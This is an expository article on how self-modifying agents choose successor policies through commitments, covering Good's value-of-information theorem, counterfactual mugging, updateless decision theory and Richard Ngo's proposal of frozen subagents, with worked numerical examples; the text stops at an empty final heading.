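# Choosing a Successor Policy by Adding Commitments: How Self-Modifying Agents Bind Their Future Selves

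## Why an agent would bind its later choices

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it believes and wants, so a person, a company or a computer program can be an agent. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each thing it might observe, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, and leave it at home otherwise". An agent is *self-modifying* if it can change the policy, beliefs or values it will act on later. A *successor policy* is the policy an agent leaves in force for its later self, or for an agent it builds. A *commitment* is a present step that makes later behaviour less open to change by what the agent learns in the meantime, such as signing a contract with a penalty clause or deleting the part of its own code that would have reconsidered a decision.

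Writers disagree about how a self-modifying agent should choose its successor policy. Richard Ngo, in a thread on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the agent build its policy by adding commitments over time. Others hold that it should fix the whole policy at the start, or commit only to what it can still cause, or keep every commitment open to revision. The dispute matters only if an agent can gain by binding itself, and a well-known theorem seems to show that it cannot.

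An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before an observation, and an *ex ante* judgement is one it makes from the prior, before the observation arrives. An *updateful* agent judges each act by its beliefs at the time, while an *updateless* agent acts on the policy that looks best ex ante, whatever it has since observed.

### The future self as a successor

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why choosing a plan for oneself is more like designing a separate agent than it seems. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside, seeing it through a screen and acting on it through a controller, and he never has to ask whether he himself will change. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, so her actions can change how she works, just as they can change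 anything else.

Alexei can take his later self for granted, but Emmy's later self is a physical object whose beliefs and goals depend partly on what she does today. *Robust Delegation* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, argues that the future self has no special status for an agent like her. Building a successor that shares her goals is essentially the same task as keeping her own goals stable. People feel a difference because human bodies allow gradual change but not copying. Emmy therefore has no neutral option. Even leaving her code alone determines what kind of agent will act in her place.

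Demski and Garrabrant describe both the initial agent and its successor as having all the power, in different ways. The initial agent decides what the successor will be, but the successor will be the one acting and may be far more intelligent. An agent that binds its successor tries to keep some control over those later actions, but this prevents the successor from fully using what it has learned.

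### The case against binding

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that, given certain assumptions, it is never worth paying to avoid a free observation. He compared an agent that chooses an act now with one that observes first and then chooses. Observing first has at least as much expected utility (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), and strictly more if there is some chance that the observation will change the choice for the better. Frank Ramsey had a version of the proof in an unpublished note, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to another forerunner, from 1931.

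The proof, as Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out, comes down to the order of two operations. Write g(k, a) for the share of act a's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation has result k. Then:

Value of choosing now = max over a of Σₖ g(k, a)

Value of looking first = Σₖ [ max over a of g(k, a) ]

An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act for all results together. Its expected utility is therefore at least as high as if it had chosen now, because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums.

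Ahmed and Salow use a racing example in *Don't Look Now*. You can bet one dollar at even odds on a horse, Red Rum, or decline, and you can listen to a free tip first. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and the horse wins 80 per cent of the time after a forecast of a win and 20 per cent after a forecast of a loss. Without the tip, betting and declining are both worth nothing on average. The policy of listening to the tip and betting only if it forecasts a win is worth an average of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × $1 = $0.30.

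By this reasoning, an agent that makes a commitment is choosing before it receives information that could improve its choice. Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds when an agent changes its mind just by thinking, provided it now trusts the change. This means that, given that its later probability for a claim will be 0.7, its present probability for that claim must be 0.7. The theorem therefore also applies to *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not computed, such as a distant digit of pi. Thinking longer before choosing thus seems as harmless as making another observation.

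The assumptions are that the agent will want later what it wants now, and that it is certain it will update by conditionalisation (that is, replace each probability by the probability given what it has learned) and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The observation must also tell the agent exactly which of several mutually exclusive possibilities holds, and making the observation must not change anything the payoffs depend on. Skyrms illustrates a breach of this last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry.

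Every reason for an agent to bind itself starts from a failure somewhere in this list.

### Tastes that change

The economist Robert Strotz studied changing preferences a decade before Good's proof. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he considers a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of goods over time. At date τ the consumer maximises the integral of λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t), where u is the enjoyment from consuming C(t) at date t and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. The weight on a given date therefore changes as that date approaches. Strotz proves that the consumer will keep to the original plan only if λ has the form kᵗ, which discounts at a constant rate. With any other form, the consumer will generally later depart from the plan that is best today, even if nothing unexpected happens.

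Suppose a person gives rewards a weight of 1 today, 0.5 tomorrow and 0.4 the day after. On Monday she plans whether to take a reward of 10 on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. The rewards are worth 5 and 6 to her on Monday, so she plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 10 and 7.5, so she takes the smaller reward. She could have predicted this on Monday. Economists call it *dynamic inconsistency* when an agent will predictably later prefer to depart from the plan it prefers now.

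Strotz gives such a person two strategies. In consistent planning, she picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. In precommitment, she removes the later option or attaches a penalty to it. His examples of precommitment include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive a nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although he could have used the interest. His epigraph is the passage from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses orders his men to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Some philosophers think a rational agent could keep to its plan without such constraints, a position known as resolute choice.

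Good's theorem does not apply to the person in the example, because it assumes that the same preferences govern the early and the late choice. But information still has value when tastes change. Strotz argues that people do not precommit far more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. An agent benefits from binding itself only when the expected loss from later departing from its plan exceeds what it could have gained by responding to new information.

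### Reasoning that goes wrong

An agent may expect its tastes to stay the same and its judgement to fail. Skyrms offers two deliberately absurd cases. In one, a captor is about to put a worm into your brain that will make you update on the opposite of whatever you observe. In the other, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then chooses the worst act available. Either agent would do better to decide now and tie its own hands. (With Ulysses it is hard to say whether the Sirens change his tastes or damage his judgement. The ropes work in both cases.)

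Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy, a self-modifying agent, can be sure that she makes only helpful changes as she finds more ways to improve herself, and that she does not alter her original goals in ways she would reject. A faulty rewrite might also damage her ability to notice the fault. This gives her a reason to make some commitments that her later reasoning cannot overturn, though a mistaken commitment would be just as hard to undo.

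Later judgement can also mislead predictably when nothing has damaged it. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand, which you can place only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, after a glance you know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So you become two-thirds confident that the position is even when it is odd, and vice versa. Now someone offers you two bets, one on odd and one on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. You would decline both before looking, but after looking you would buy one, and it would always lose. The case assumes that you can have evidence without knowing exactly which evidence you have, and epistemologists dispute this assumption. If it is right, an agent that foresaw the problem would refuse to look or forbid itself to bet.

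Ahmed and Salow's repair, which is useful well beyond clocks, replaces "look before you leap" with the recommendation that an agent make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Suppose you must bet on heads or tails and can let the bet depend on whether it rains. You have four rules to choose from: heads either way, tails either way, heads if rain and tails if dry, or the reverse. Since these include both original options, the best rule is at least as good as the better of those two. You don't need to learn the answer yourself. In the clock case, a computer that could read the clock exactly and was told to bet on the correct parity would win you 40 cents every time.

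Each of those four rules is a policy. One way to carry out a policy is to learn something and then decide, which leaves the final decision to the later self. When the later self will handle the information badly, another mechanism may carry out the better policy.

### Branches that did not happen

In the failures described so far, the earlier self has reason to distrust the later one. Vladimir Nesov devised a problem in which the later self has the same preferences and reasons without error, but still does something the earlier self would have paid to prevent. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

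Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying means the loss of $100 and refusing costs nothing. What has changed is the probability of heads. It was one half, the agent has correctly updated it to zero, and the $10,000 has dropped out of the sum along with it. In this sense updating removes an agent's concern for the branches that did not happen. Good's proof does not cover the case, because it takes the payoff in each possible state to depend on the act the agent performs in that state. Here the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

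The main theories of rational choice disagree on whether the agent should pay. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by the outcome to expect, given that the agent performs them. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should not pay under either theory, since the toss is over. Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a family of theories that Wei Dai started, the agent should follow the policy that is best ex ante, and so should pay.

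An updateful agent that heard of the game in advance would also want to pay, and could arrange to. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks and you refuse. Once tails has come up, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that considers only present consequences pays. In the problem as Nesov poses it, however, you learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so the hard question is whether an agent should pay when it never had the chance to bind itself.

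Readers of the post objected that the case for paying Omega depends on the prior. A second predictor, "No-mega", might give $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only while p is below about one third. The objection doesn't remove the reason to commit, but it shows that an agent that binds itself to a policy can lose money if the probabilities it held at the time were wrong.

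### Other agents who predict or watch

Omega is a strange figure, but agents often face others who react to what they are disposed to do. In Skyrms's variant of Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a good predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to also take a transparent box holding $1,000. An agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. But if the predictor offers a free look inside first, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who look, the agent declines. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

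Followers of CDT face similar traps. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box, with the option of first checking whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to check, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two predictions equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box and expect $1. If you check, you become confident that she predicted it and take the black box, which you now expect to contain only 50 cents. Checking does harm because the predictor filled the boxes according to whether she expected you to check, regardless of the weather.

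The most familiar case, the game of Chicken, needs no predictor. Two drivers, Ann and Ben, head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs, with Ann's first, are as follows.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ben thinks Ann will go straight with probability p, going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p to him, and swerving is worth −p. Going straight is therefore better for him only when p is less than one tenth. If Ann locks her steering wheel in plain view before he decides, p becomes 1 for Ben. Going straight is then worth −10 to him and swerving −1, so he swerves and Ann gets +1.

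If Ann had only announced that she would go straight, Ben would have had little reason to believe her. He knows that if he went straight anyway and she could still steer, she would prefer −1 to −10 and swerve. The lock helps her because it removes her ability to respond sensibly to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that it is not a universal advantage in conflict to be "inalienably and manifestly rational". It also retells Derek Parfit's story of a man who takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that a robber's threats can no longer influence him.

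Chicken also shows that information can leave an agent worse off, even when it is free. Suppose that Ben can see Ann's move before making his own, and that Ann knows this. She goes straight, and Ben's best reply is to swerve, which gives him −1. If neither could see the other's move, each would go straight one time in ten in the symmetric equilibrium, with an expected payoff of −0.1. Seeing Ann's move therefore leaves Ben 0.9 worse off, and he would gain by giving up that ability, provided Ann knew that he had.

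Ann's lock works only if Ben sees it and is still free to swerve. Ben has the same reason to lock his own wheel first, which makes the game a commitment race. If both lock their wheels before either notices, each gets −10.

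## Building a successor policy one commitment at a time

Ngo arrived at his view through a complaint about UDT2, a version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited time to think. His thread consists of short, informal posts that he revises as he goes. He says he has not thought about the matter very much and does not know whether others have already discussed it. He tries several times to repair UDT2 before he proposes anything about commitments.

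### How UDT2 picks an act

Suppose an agent is in epistemic state Y, which is everything it now believes and how confident it is of each thing. It has a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. To make a decision under UDT2, the agent takes three steps:

1. It goes back to an earlier epistemic state X and reasons from there in the manner of EDT. Ngo calls this combination the non-updated agent.
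2. It spends a small amount of time looking for the policy P that maximises U according to the expectations in X.
3. It applies P to its present state and does what P(Y) prescribes.

In counterfactual mugging, X is the agent's state before the toss, and Y includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Paying on tails is the better policy when judged from X, so P prescribes it. The agent knows it lost the toss, but it uses this knowledge only to determine which part of the policy applies.

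The non-updated agent has less information and less time to think than the present agent. This does no harm in the mugging, because the only relevant thing it lacks is the result of the toss. The earlier X is, the more the non-updated agent lacks.

### Whose values the earlier agent should use

Under UDT2, an agent sets aside its current information but keeps its utility function, which Ngo finds suspicious. If the agent goes back to early enough beliefs, it won't know who or where it is, and he asks how it could then know what it cares about. For example, a forty-year-old woman who loves her children might have to plan for their sake using only what she believed at fifteen, when she knew nothing about them.

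Ngo's first repair is to make the utility function an input to the policy. P(Y, U) then prescribes an act for every combination of what the agent might know and want, and the earlier agent looks for the policy that does best across all the utility functions it expects to have. This requires adding up the utilities of agents who want different things, and Ngo notes that there is no canonical way to do so. Multiplying every number in a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change the agent's behavior, but it makes that function count a thousand times as much in the sum.

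Ngo then has the earlier agent choose a value-learning rule V together with the policy. V(Y) is the utility function that the agent should have once it reaches state Y, and V must put all these functions on one scale. The earlier agent looks for the pair (P, V) whose actions score highest under V(Y), given the states Y that it expects from X. Ngo withdrew this version in an edit, saying that it does not work but not explaining why. One problem is that if each pair is scored by its own values, the best pair will have values that anything satisfies, such as a V that gives every outcome the highest possible score.

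In his last version, the agent goes back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, as well as to X, and chooses P and V to maximise U′. Some of these preferences are about how its values should develop. The fifteen-year-old may hope, for instance, that she will love whatever family she has and will not become greedy. A V that leads her to love her children therefore does well under U′, although she knows nothing about them yet.

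It follows that the earlier agent can tell the present one to change its utility function, so a commitment of this kind covers what the agent will want as well as what it will do. Ngo admits that such an instruction is odd, but thinks it may be no odder than telling the agent to change its policy, since everyone acquired their values through some earlier process. He expects P and V to be inseparable in practice, and he thinks the change brings UDT closer to an ethical theory.

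### Values as one more observation

One reader replied that none of this requires a new theory, because UDT already handles observations. The agent can maximise a quantity U whose content it does not yet know, and treat the output of V as a number it observes.

An older example from LessWrong shows how that would work. An AI does not know whether puppies or rainbows are what matters, and rainbows are easier to make. UDT ranks policies, and a policy can depend on evidence, so an updateless AI can still respond to later evidence even though rainbows look better by its prior. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, rainbows are worth 100 if they are what matters, and puppies are worth 80 if they are. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Making whichever one reliable evidence favours has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90.

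The AI in this example never has to weigh one set of values against the other, because what it makes in a puppy world matters only there. It would choose the same policy whatever positive weights it gave them. Comparing utilities becomes difficult again when two possible later selves draw on the same resources, so that giving more to one leaves less for the other.

Ngo answered that an agent can't observe values directly, so it needs a value-learning algorithm, V, to work out a utility function from experience. The reader agreed, but said that UDT could run on top of any V Ngo supplied. Ngo objected that an agent that picks V at the start of time and then reads off the results has rigid values, even if V is as open-ended as running a copy of the agent that thinks about ethics. Real agents form their values slowly, while their concepts and ways of planning are also changing, and V hides that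 process.

The two also disagreed about bargains across possible worlds. Ngo imagines a world L, where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips hard, and a world P, where it is the other way round. You want only paperclips, and you are in L. Someone who wants only lollipops asks for all your resources. He says that, before he knew which world this was, he committed to give all of his to paperclip-maximisers in P if they would give him all of theirs in L.

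Under UDT, you should keep the bargain because you would have expected more paperclips with it than without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of you has one unit of resources, which makes 100 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one, and the two worlds were equally likely. Without the bargain, you would have expected 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5 paperclips. With it, you would have expected 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100.

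The reader feared that an agent that reasons this way would be "mugged everywhere", giving up its resources in every world where its goals are hard to achieve for the sake of worlds where they would have been easy. Ngo replied that a policy isn't wrong just because it sometimes loses out. But he would still refuse a pain-maximiser who demanded everything on the grounds that pain had turned out easier to create than pleasure. Neither offered a rule for telling acceptable bargains from unacceptable ones, and the reader doubted that any sharp line exists.

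Another reader defended UDT2 by noting that people devised it on the assumption that an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge. Going back to X was a way of preserving the preferences the agent had then, and any different utility function it had acquired since would have counted as a bug. Ngo accepted the history and said that he was looking for another way to frame the subject. His objection therefore doesn't count against UDT2 for agents with fixed values. For agents whose values develop, he had come to distrust the idea of going back to a non-updated agent and letting it make commitments.

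### Subagents that keep their vote

In Ngo's alternative, an agent consists of several subagents, and each of them votes on its decisions. To make a commitment, the agent stops updating one subagent but lets it go on voting. That part becomes a *frozen subagent*. The agent may freeze another part later, and another after that. Its successor policy is the behaviour that results when the frozen subagents and those that still learn vote together, so the agent never has to draw up the policy as a whole. (A reader objected that UDT proper makes no such series of commitments, because one past version of the agent settles everything.)

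Ngo compares this to a stop-gradient, a device from machine learning. To train a neural network, a program calculates the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change if each of its parameters changed slightly, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Suppose the network's output is

y = f(x; θ) + stop(g(x; φ)),

where x is the input and θ and φ are two groups of parameters. The stop operation passes on the value of g unchanged, but the gradient calculation treats that value as a constant. Training therefore adjusts θ and leaves φ alone. A frozen subagent is like g: it contributes to what the agent does, but it no longer learns from the results.

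The comparison also points to a difficulty that Ngo does not discuss. Suppose f is a single adjustable number, g is always 3, and the target output in the training data is 1. Training will move f to −2, and the output will be the same as it would have been without g. Subagents that still learn could cancel out a frozen one in the same way, by voting more strongly in the opposite direction. A commitment will last only if the other subagents cannot offset the frozen one's share of the vote.

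UDT2 requires the agent to return to an earlier epistemic state, while in Ngo's model that state is still active. The frozen subagent also has its own earlier values, so there is no question of whether it may use today's utility function. But the agent still has to decide how much each subagent's vote should count, which is another form of the problem of adding up different utilities. Ngo does not propose a voting rule.

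A present self might ask why it should listen to its past self. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, suggests treating the puzzles of updateless choice as a matter of cooperating with your past self. The post treats this as a consideration from outside decision theory and claims that it leads to exactly the same recommendations. A self that cooperates for this reason could presumably also decide to stop. Ngo's model depends less on the present self's willingness to cooperate, because the past self already has a vote.

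### Binding that can give way

A frozen subagent can lose a vote, so it binds the agent only softly. To see how softly, suppose the agent takes the act with the highest weighted total:

Total(a) = w × F(a) + (1 − w) × L(a)

Here F(a) is the frozen subagent's score for act a, L(a) is the score from the subagents that still learn, and w is the frozen subagent's share of the vote. Many other rules would also fit Ngo's description.

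In counterfactual mugging, the agent freezes a subagent before the coin toss. After tails, the frozen subagent still scores paying at 4,950, the value paying had before the toss, while the learning subagents score it at −100. All of them score refusing at 0. If the frozen subagent has a share w of the vote, the agent pays when 4,950w is greater than 100(1 − w), which means w must be above about 2 per cent.

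Now suppose the agent urgently needs the $100 for medicine, so losing it would be as bad as losing $10,000 would normally be. With half the vote, the frozen subagent contributes 2,475 in favour of paying and the others contribute 5,000 against, so the agent refuses. The frozen subagent only makes some options harder to choose. An agent that had deleted its ability to refuse would have paid anyway, because a hard constraint removes an option whatever the agent learns.

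Soft binding therefore protects an agent from some of its own mistakes, but it is less useful against an opponent. Suppose that in the game of Chicken, Ann relies on a frozen subagent instead of a locked steering wheel, and Ben is already going straight. Ann's learning part values going straight at −10 and swerving at −1. Her frozen part judges policies as they looked in advance. It values never swerving at +1, because Ben would foresee it and give way, and yielding at −1, because Ben would foresee that and go straight. If the frozen part has weight w, Ann goes straight only if 2w is greater than 9(1 − w), which requires w to be above about 82 per cent. A frozen subagent with that much weight is nearly as rigid as a lock, and Ben would also need some way to see it.

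### What a commitment costs

According to Ngo, a commitment burdens an agent more when the frozen subagent votes in stupid ways more often or takes more space to store. He expects the storage burden to be small because he assumes agents will become much smarter over time.

That assumption matters because if an agent doubles in size every year, a full copy of its present self will be less than a thousandth of its size after ten years. Even if it stored a full copy every year, all the old copies together would take up less room than the current agent. An agent that had stopped growing would need as much space for each copy as it takes up itself. It would also have to consult every copy before each decision, and Ngo doesn't account for the computation this would take.

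Foolish votes are the more serious cost. Consider a commitment that gains the agent 100 in 10 per cent of situations, loses it 20 in 30 per cent, and makes no difference in the rest. These figures are invented, but the method is general:

0.10 × 100 − 0.30 × 20 = 10 − 6 = +4 per situation

If the commitment misfires in 60 per cent of situations, it is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the agent would do better without it. It breaks even at 50 per cent. So a commitment can be worth making even if it does harm three times as often as good, as long as each good result is large enough.

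The other subagents can improve on this if they outvote the frozen one at the right times. Suppose the commitment misfires in 60 per cent of situations. If the others block half of the misfires and none of the successes, the commitment's value rises from −2 back to +4. If they block half of both, its value is 5 − 6 = −1. But successes and misfires can look alike at the time. Paying Omega $100 after tails looks like a loss to a subagent that has updated on the toss, and so does paying a fraud who claims to be Omega. To tell the two apart, the learning subagents would have to understand what the commitment was for.

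A frozen subagent is also likely to vote worse as time passes. It has only the concepts it had when the agent froze it, and it may face choices it cannot describe with them. The agent must then translate the situation for it, and whichever part of the agent does this gains influence over the vote.

### Fear, anger and trauma

Ngo sees a striking similarity between frozen subagents and trapped priors in human psychology. A trapped prior is a belief so strong that contrary experience no longer shifts it. Someone with a phobia of dogs may meet a dozen friendly ones and still be just as afraid. In Ngo's terms, part of this person's brain still votes but has stopped updating.

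He does not think this is merely a defect. An animal needs a strong fear of death to survive, and a culture is more likely to persist if it can indoctrinate children lastingly. In a line he calls somewhat provocative, he writes that "trauma is evolution's approach to implementing UDT". His examples include a person who gets very angry at a certain kind of mistreatment, and one whom society traumatised into conformity when young and who keeps obeying after better options have appeared.

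The angry person fits the theory well. An outburst may hurt him more than the offence did, but people who expect it leave him alone. He benefits when nobody provokes him, much as the agent who would pay Omega benefits when the coin lands heads. For this to work, he must also stay angry even if he later thinks it isn't worth the trouble.

The conformist fits UDT less well, because a UDT agent follows the policy that was best by its own earlier judgement. The frightened child made no such judgement. Other people did the binding and received much of the benefit. Indoctrination, likewise, may explain why a culture lasts, but not why a person would choose to be bound by it.

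The fear of death may not need an updateless explanation. An animal cannot safely test which falls are fatal, so it benefits from starting with a fear that persists after a few harmless climbs. Collecting this information is dangerous, whereas Good's theorem concerns information that can be gathered without any loss. An updateful designer, considering only the fear's causal effects, would give the animal the same fear.

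The idea that natural selection favoured trauma because it binds people is speculative. *Trauma Learning* (2023), a blog post, suggests a different explanation, which is also a guess. It says that trauma almost always reduces fitness and could have persisted only as a side effect of something very useful, perhaps our capacity to learn from unpleasant experiences, such as the disapproval through which people once learned the rules of their tribe. If that is right, trauma is a failure of learning rather than a strategy for binding people.

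If trauma evolved as a form of commitment towards other people, it should arise mainly where others can foresee the victim's behaviour and respond to it. But earthquakes and car crashes also cause lasting trauma, and anger can't deter an earthquake. This slightly favours the side-effect account, though a crude mechanism that evolved for social threats might also respond to other dangers.

Ngo uses "trauma" broadly, including for a strict upbringing and a quick temper, so findings about post-traumatic stress disorder may not apply to everything the word covers. *Trauma, Adaptation, and Resilience* (2009), a chapter on trauma in human evolution and culture, also warns that some mental health professionals and many media pundits have abused that label.

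The comparison is more useful for showing the drawbacks of commitments. Ngo says that trauma is deeply suboptimal in many ways, and that UDT commitments are too, because agents make them too early to work out better alternatives. For example, the part of the obedient adult that learned to obey was shaped only by the dangers and choices of his childhood, but it still influences his decisions about his job and marriage.

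### Honouring every past self

An agent that freezes subagents can choose which ones to keep. A stricter agent would respect every commitment that any of its past selves would have made, even if none of them did. A reader of the thread argued that an idealised past self is no easier to trick than the present one, because it can survey every possibility in advance. The reader assumed that this past self is not also ignorant of mathematics, but Ngo thinks a full theory must eventually cover past selves that are. Ngo gave two reasons to doubt the reader's argument.

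His first concerns attackers. An agent that has existed for T periods and honours the commitments of all its past selves gives an attacker T targets, and the attacker needs only one of them to accept a bad commitment. If each self independently has a 1 per cent chance of accepting one, the chance that at least one of 100 selves does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Independence is a strong assumption because successive selves resemble each other. If all 100 would fall for exactly the same tricks, the chance would stay at 1 per cent. A real agent would be somewhere between these two cases, and an attacker could look for the self that differs most from the rest.

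Ngo's remedy is for the agent to raise its threshold for making commitments over time. He gives no formula, but the table shows how fast the risk of a bad commitment must fall. It lists the chance of at least one bad commitment when the self at time t has the stated chance of making one, independently of the other selves.

| Number of past selves | Chance stays at 0.01 | Chance falls as 0.01/t | Chance falls as 0.01/t² |
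|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 7.2% | 1.6% |

With 0.01/t the total risk keeps growing, though slowly, and it approaches certainty if the agent lasts long enough. With 0.01/t² it never reaches 1.7 per cent, because

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.0164.

This limit holds whether or not the events are independent, because the chance that at least one of them happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

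Such a schedule allows the hundredth self a risk of only one in a million, so that self will have to reject many commitments that would have been beneficial. It also gives the first self about three fifths of the total risk, even though it knows least. An agent could instead be strict at first, relax once it is better informed, and become strict again later, as long as the sum of the risks stays small.

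If the threshold is a large expected benefit, an attacker can meet it by promising more. A weighted vote has the same weakness, because a subagent with 1 per cent of the vote can still win if someone has convinced it that the stakes are enormous. A threshold that demands better evidence, or a cap on how high any subagent may score an act, would be harder to exploit.

Ngo's second reason is that prediction errors compound. If the agent goes back to an earlier past self, that self had to predict further ahead. Suppose a commitment benefits the agent only if a series of predictions all come true, and each has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. All of them come true about 60 per cent of the time if there are 10 predictions, and about 8 per cent of the time if there are 50.

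Here Ngo suggests a higher threshold for commitments whose benefits lie further in the future. If the agent loses 50 when a commitment fails, it needs to gain at least 34 when one succeeds to break even over 10 links, and about 600 over 50 links.

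## Fixing the whole policy at the start

Thresholds like these matter to an agent that keeps making commitments over time. A reader of Ngo's thread objected that under UDT there is no such series of commitments, because an idealised past agent, which never physically existed, chooses a single policy once. Later versions of the agent only apply it. The policy specifies exactly what the agent will do after every possible observation, so the reader thought it misleading to call it a collection of commitments.

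### A decision as the output of a program

Wei Dai described the first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, in the August 2009 LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. This was less than five months after Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

Dai takes the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and must return an output Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of something else. Every program that runs S on X will then receive Y, as will every program that runs a different algorithm whose outputs always match those of S. The physical world can count as a program with S running somewhere inside it. A predictor that simulates the AI runs S a second time, so the same choice of output determines what happens there too.

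The AI may not know which program describes its world, so it considers many and gives each a weight. For each possible output, it estimates how these programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents this as a small change to EDT. If o is what the agent has observed and a is an act, then:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[U | o, a]

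UDT 1.0: choose the a that maximises E[U | the agent does a whenever it observes o]

The second expectation comes from the prior. The observation determines which act the agent is choosing, but it doesn't rule out any world.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program with two branches. In one, the program runs S with the input that the coin has gone against the AI, and subtracts $100 if S pays. In the other, it runs Omega's prediction of S on the same input, and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts payment. Omega's predictions need not be perfect. If they are right with probability r, the expected value in dollars is −50 + 5,000r for paying and 5,000(1 − r) for refusing, so the AI pays whenever r is above 50.5 per cent.

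An AI that fixes its whole policy at the start can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI must give the probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. The best policy is to answer 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, as ordinary updating would. The AI chooses this policy because responding to earlier draws scores better, over all possible orders, than ignoring them. Updating and UDT can give different answers when what the agent would do in one situation affects its payoff in another.

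Dai left two large problems open. The AI needs a way to judge the consequences of its outputs when it cannot compute them exactly, and Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition" that does this. Someone must also translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about how programs run.

### From single acts to a whole policy

UDT 1.0 chooses an output only for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that an agent doing this for every input would end up with the best overall policy. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on making the theory computable, quotes him later admitting that he had found an apparent counterexample.

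A simple case of the same kind comes from LessWrong. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks it would have chosen $10 on tails with probability q. If it treats the two choices as independent, the expected value in dollars is 10q for choosing $10 and 20(1 − q) for choosing $20, so it chooses $10 whenever q is above two thirds. If it reasons the same way on tails, it chooses $10 there too, as it expected, and gets $10 when it could have had $20.

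UDT 1.1, which Dai published in 2010, compares whole policies instead.

| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | nothing |
| $20 | $10 | nothing |

The agent picks the second policy and then does what it prescribes for the side that came up. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the general rule. For each mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

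EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

Here E is one way the world might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent assigns to E if it implements f. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility, and when it receives input X, it returns f*(X). As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

*UDT1.01* explains the earlier failure by treating the agent in each situation as a separate player in a game. The players share a utility function but can still get stuck with a worse outcome. If both choose $10, neither gains by switching alone. They do better only if something chooses for both.

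### What a single choice achieves

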